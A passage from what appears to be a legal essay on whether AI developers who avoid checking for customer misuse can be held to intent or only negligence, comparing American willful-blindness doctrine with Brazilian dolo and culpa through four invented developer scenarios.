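The paper's main example doesn't help its argument. It quotes a lawsuit by a woman who spent three days in jail because a warrant listed her details instead of those of someone with a similar name, and the quoted passage doesn't mention AI. Mesquita and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask Congress to define the duty of care and create an offence of failing in it. That offence would be much less necessary if existing law already treated such failures as dolo.

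### Four developers

The test is easiest to judge on cases that differ in only a few facts. All four of these are invented.

- **The cancelled test.** A company sells an AI agent that writes software. A first review suggests that one customer is a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment. The analyst puts the chance at 90% and proposes a two-hour follow-up. The head of product writes back: "Cancel it. I don't want a report saying we knew."
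- **The test nobody thought of.** A start-up sells a tool for writing marketing emails. Its competitors all test whether such tools will help to steal passwords. Nobody at the start-up has ever thought of this, and a thief uses the tool.
- **The short logs.** A chatbot that gives legal advice has deleted conversations after seven days ever since it opened, to protect its users. A year later the police ask about a man who used it to plan blackmail, and the records are gone.
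- **The split teams.** At a company that makes AI phone agents, the payments team can see that one account pays with cards in twelve different names. The support team has complaints from pensioners about its calls. A third team has seen its scripts, in which a grandson needs bail money. No team can see the others' records.

| | Cancelled test | Test nobody thought of | Short logs | Split teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
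| Aware of a high probability? | Yes, if she believed the analyst | No | No | Nobody, except perhaps whoever split them |
| Cheap, lawful check? | Yes | Yes | Not after seven days | Yes, comparing the records |
| Decision not to run it? | Yes, in writing | No | No, only a general rule about deletion | Depends on why the teams are separate |
| To avoid the answer? | Very probably | No | No | Depends on the same thing |
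| Sincere belief that it was false? | No sign of one | Nobody considered it | Nobody considered it | Nobody considered it, unless the split was deliberate |
| Result | Intent | Negligence | Negligence at most | Negligence, or intent if someone designed the ignorance |

The head of product is in the weakest position, though her email is slightly ambiguous. She says she doesn't want a *report*, which could mean that she was already sure and wanted no paper trail. If so, she had actual knowledge, and the prosecutor should allege that instead of willful blindness. Either way, it would hurt her if the company normally ran these follow-ups. Her best defence would be that she thought the analyst was an alarmist, but the words "saying we knew" make that hard to believe. If the first review had shown only that the agent could write ransomware, a charge of knowingly helping this gang wouldn't fit.

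The start-up is a good target for a negligence claim, because its competitors' tests show what a reasonable developer does. If the founder used to run a bank's fraud department, a prosecutor might try to prove more than negligence by arguing, as in the exporter's case, that someone with her experience must have deliberately avoided finding out. Her experience makes it more likely that she thought of the danger, but doesn't prove it. If she never thought of it, a Brazilian court should find culpa, which for most crimes means an acquittal.

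The legal chatbot's seven-day rule came before any warning and had a good reason, so at worst seven days was carelessly short. But the questions have to be asked again once the police letter arrives. If the police write that the man is still using the service, the company can keep his conversations from then on, if the law allows it. If a manager finds the letter convincing and responds by cutting the seven days to one hour, the answer to all of the first four questions is probably yes. If she merely leaves the old rule in place and the account open, her conduct is better described as reckless.

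In the case of the split teams, an American prosecutor might rely on *Bank of New England* to argue that the company knew everything its teams knew. Between them, the bank's employees knew all the parts of a reporting rule, so combining their knowledge was enough to show that the bank knew the rule. Combining what the company's teams knew would show only that it knew about twelve cards, some complaints and a script about bail. Those facts suggest a fraudster, but nobody had connected them. A court that draws the inference for the company is deciding what the company should have realised, which is constructive knowledge.

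The case would be different if the chief executive had separated the teams after an adviser told her that anyone who saw all three sets of records would have to close the account. If she took that to mean the customer was very probably a fraudster, the suspicion, the decision and the motive would all be hers. An American court could convict her and, through her, the company. In Brazil, prosecutors could charge her but not the company, because fraud isn't an environmental crime.
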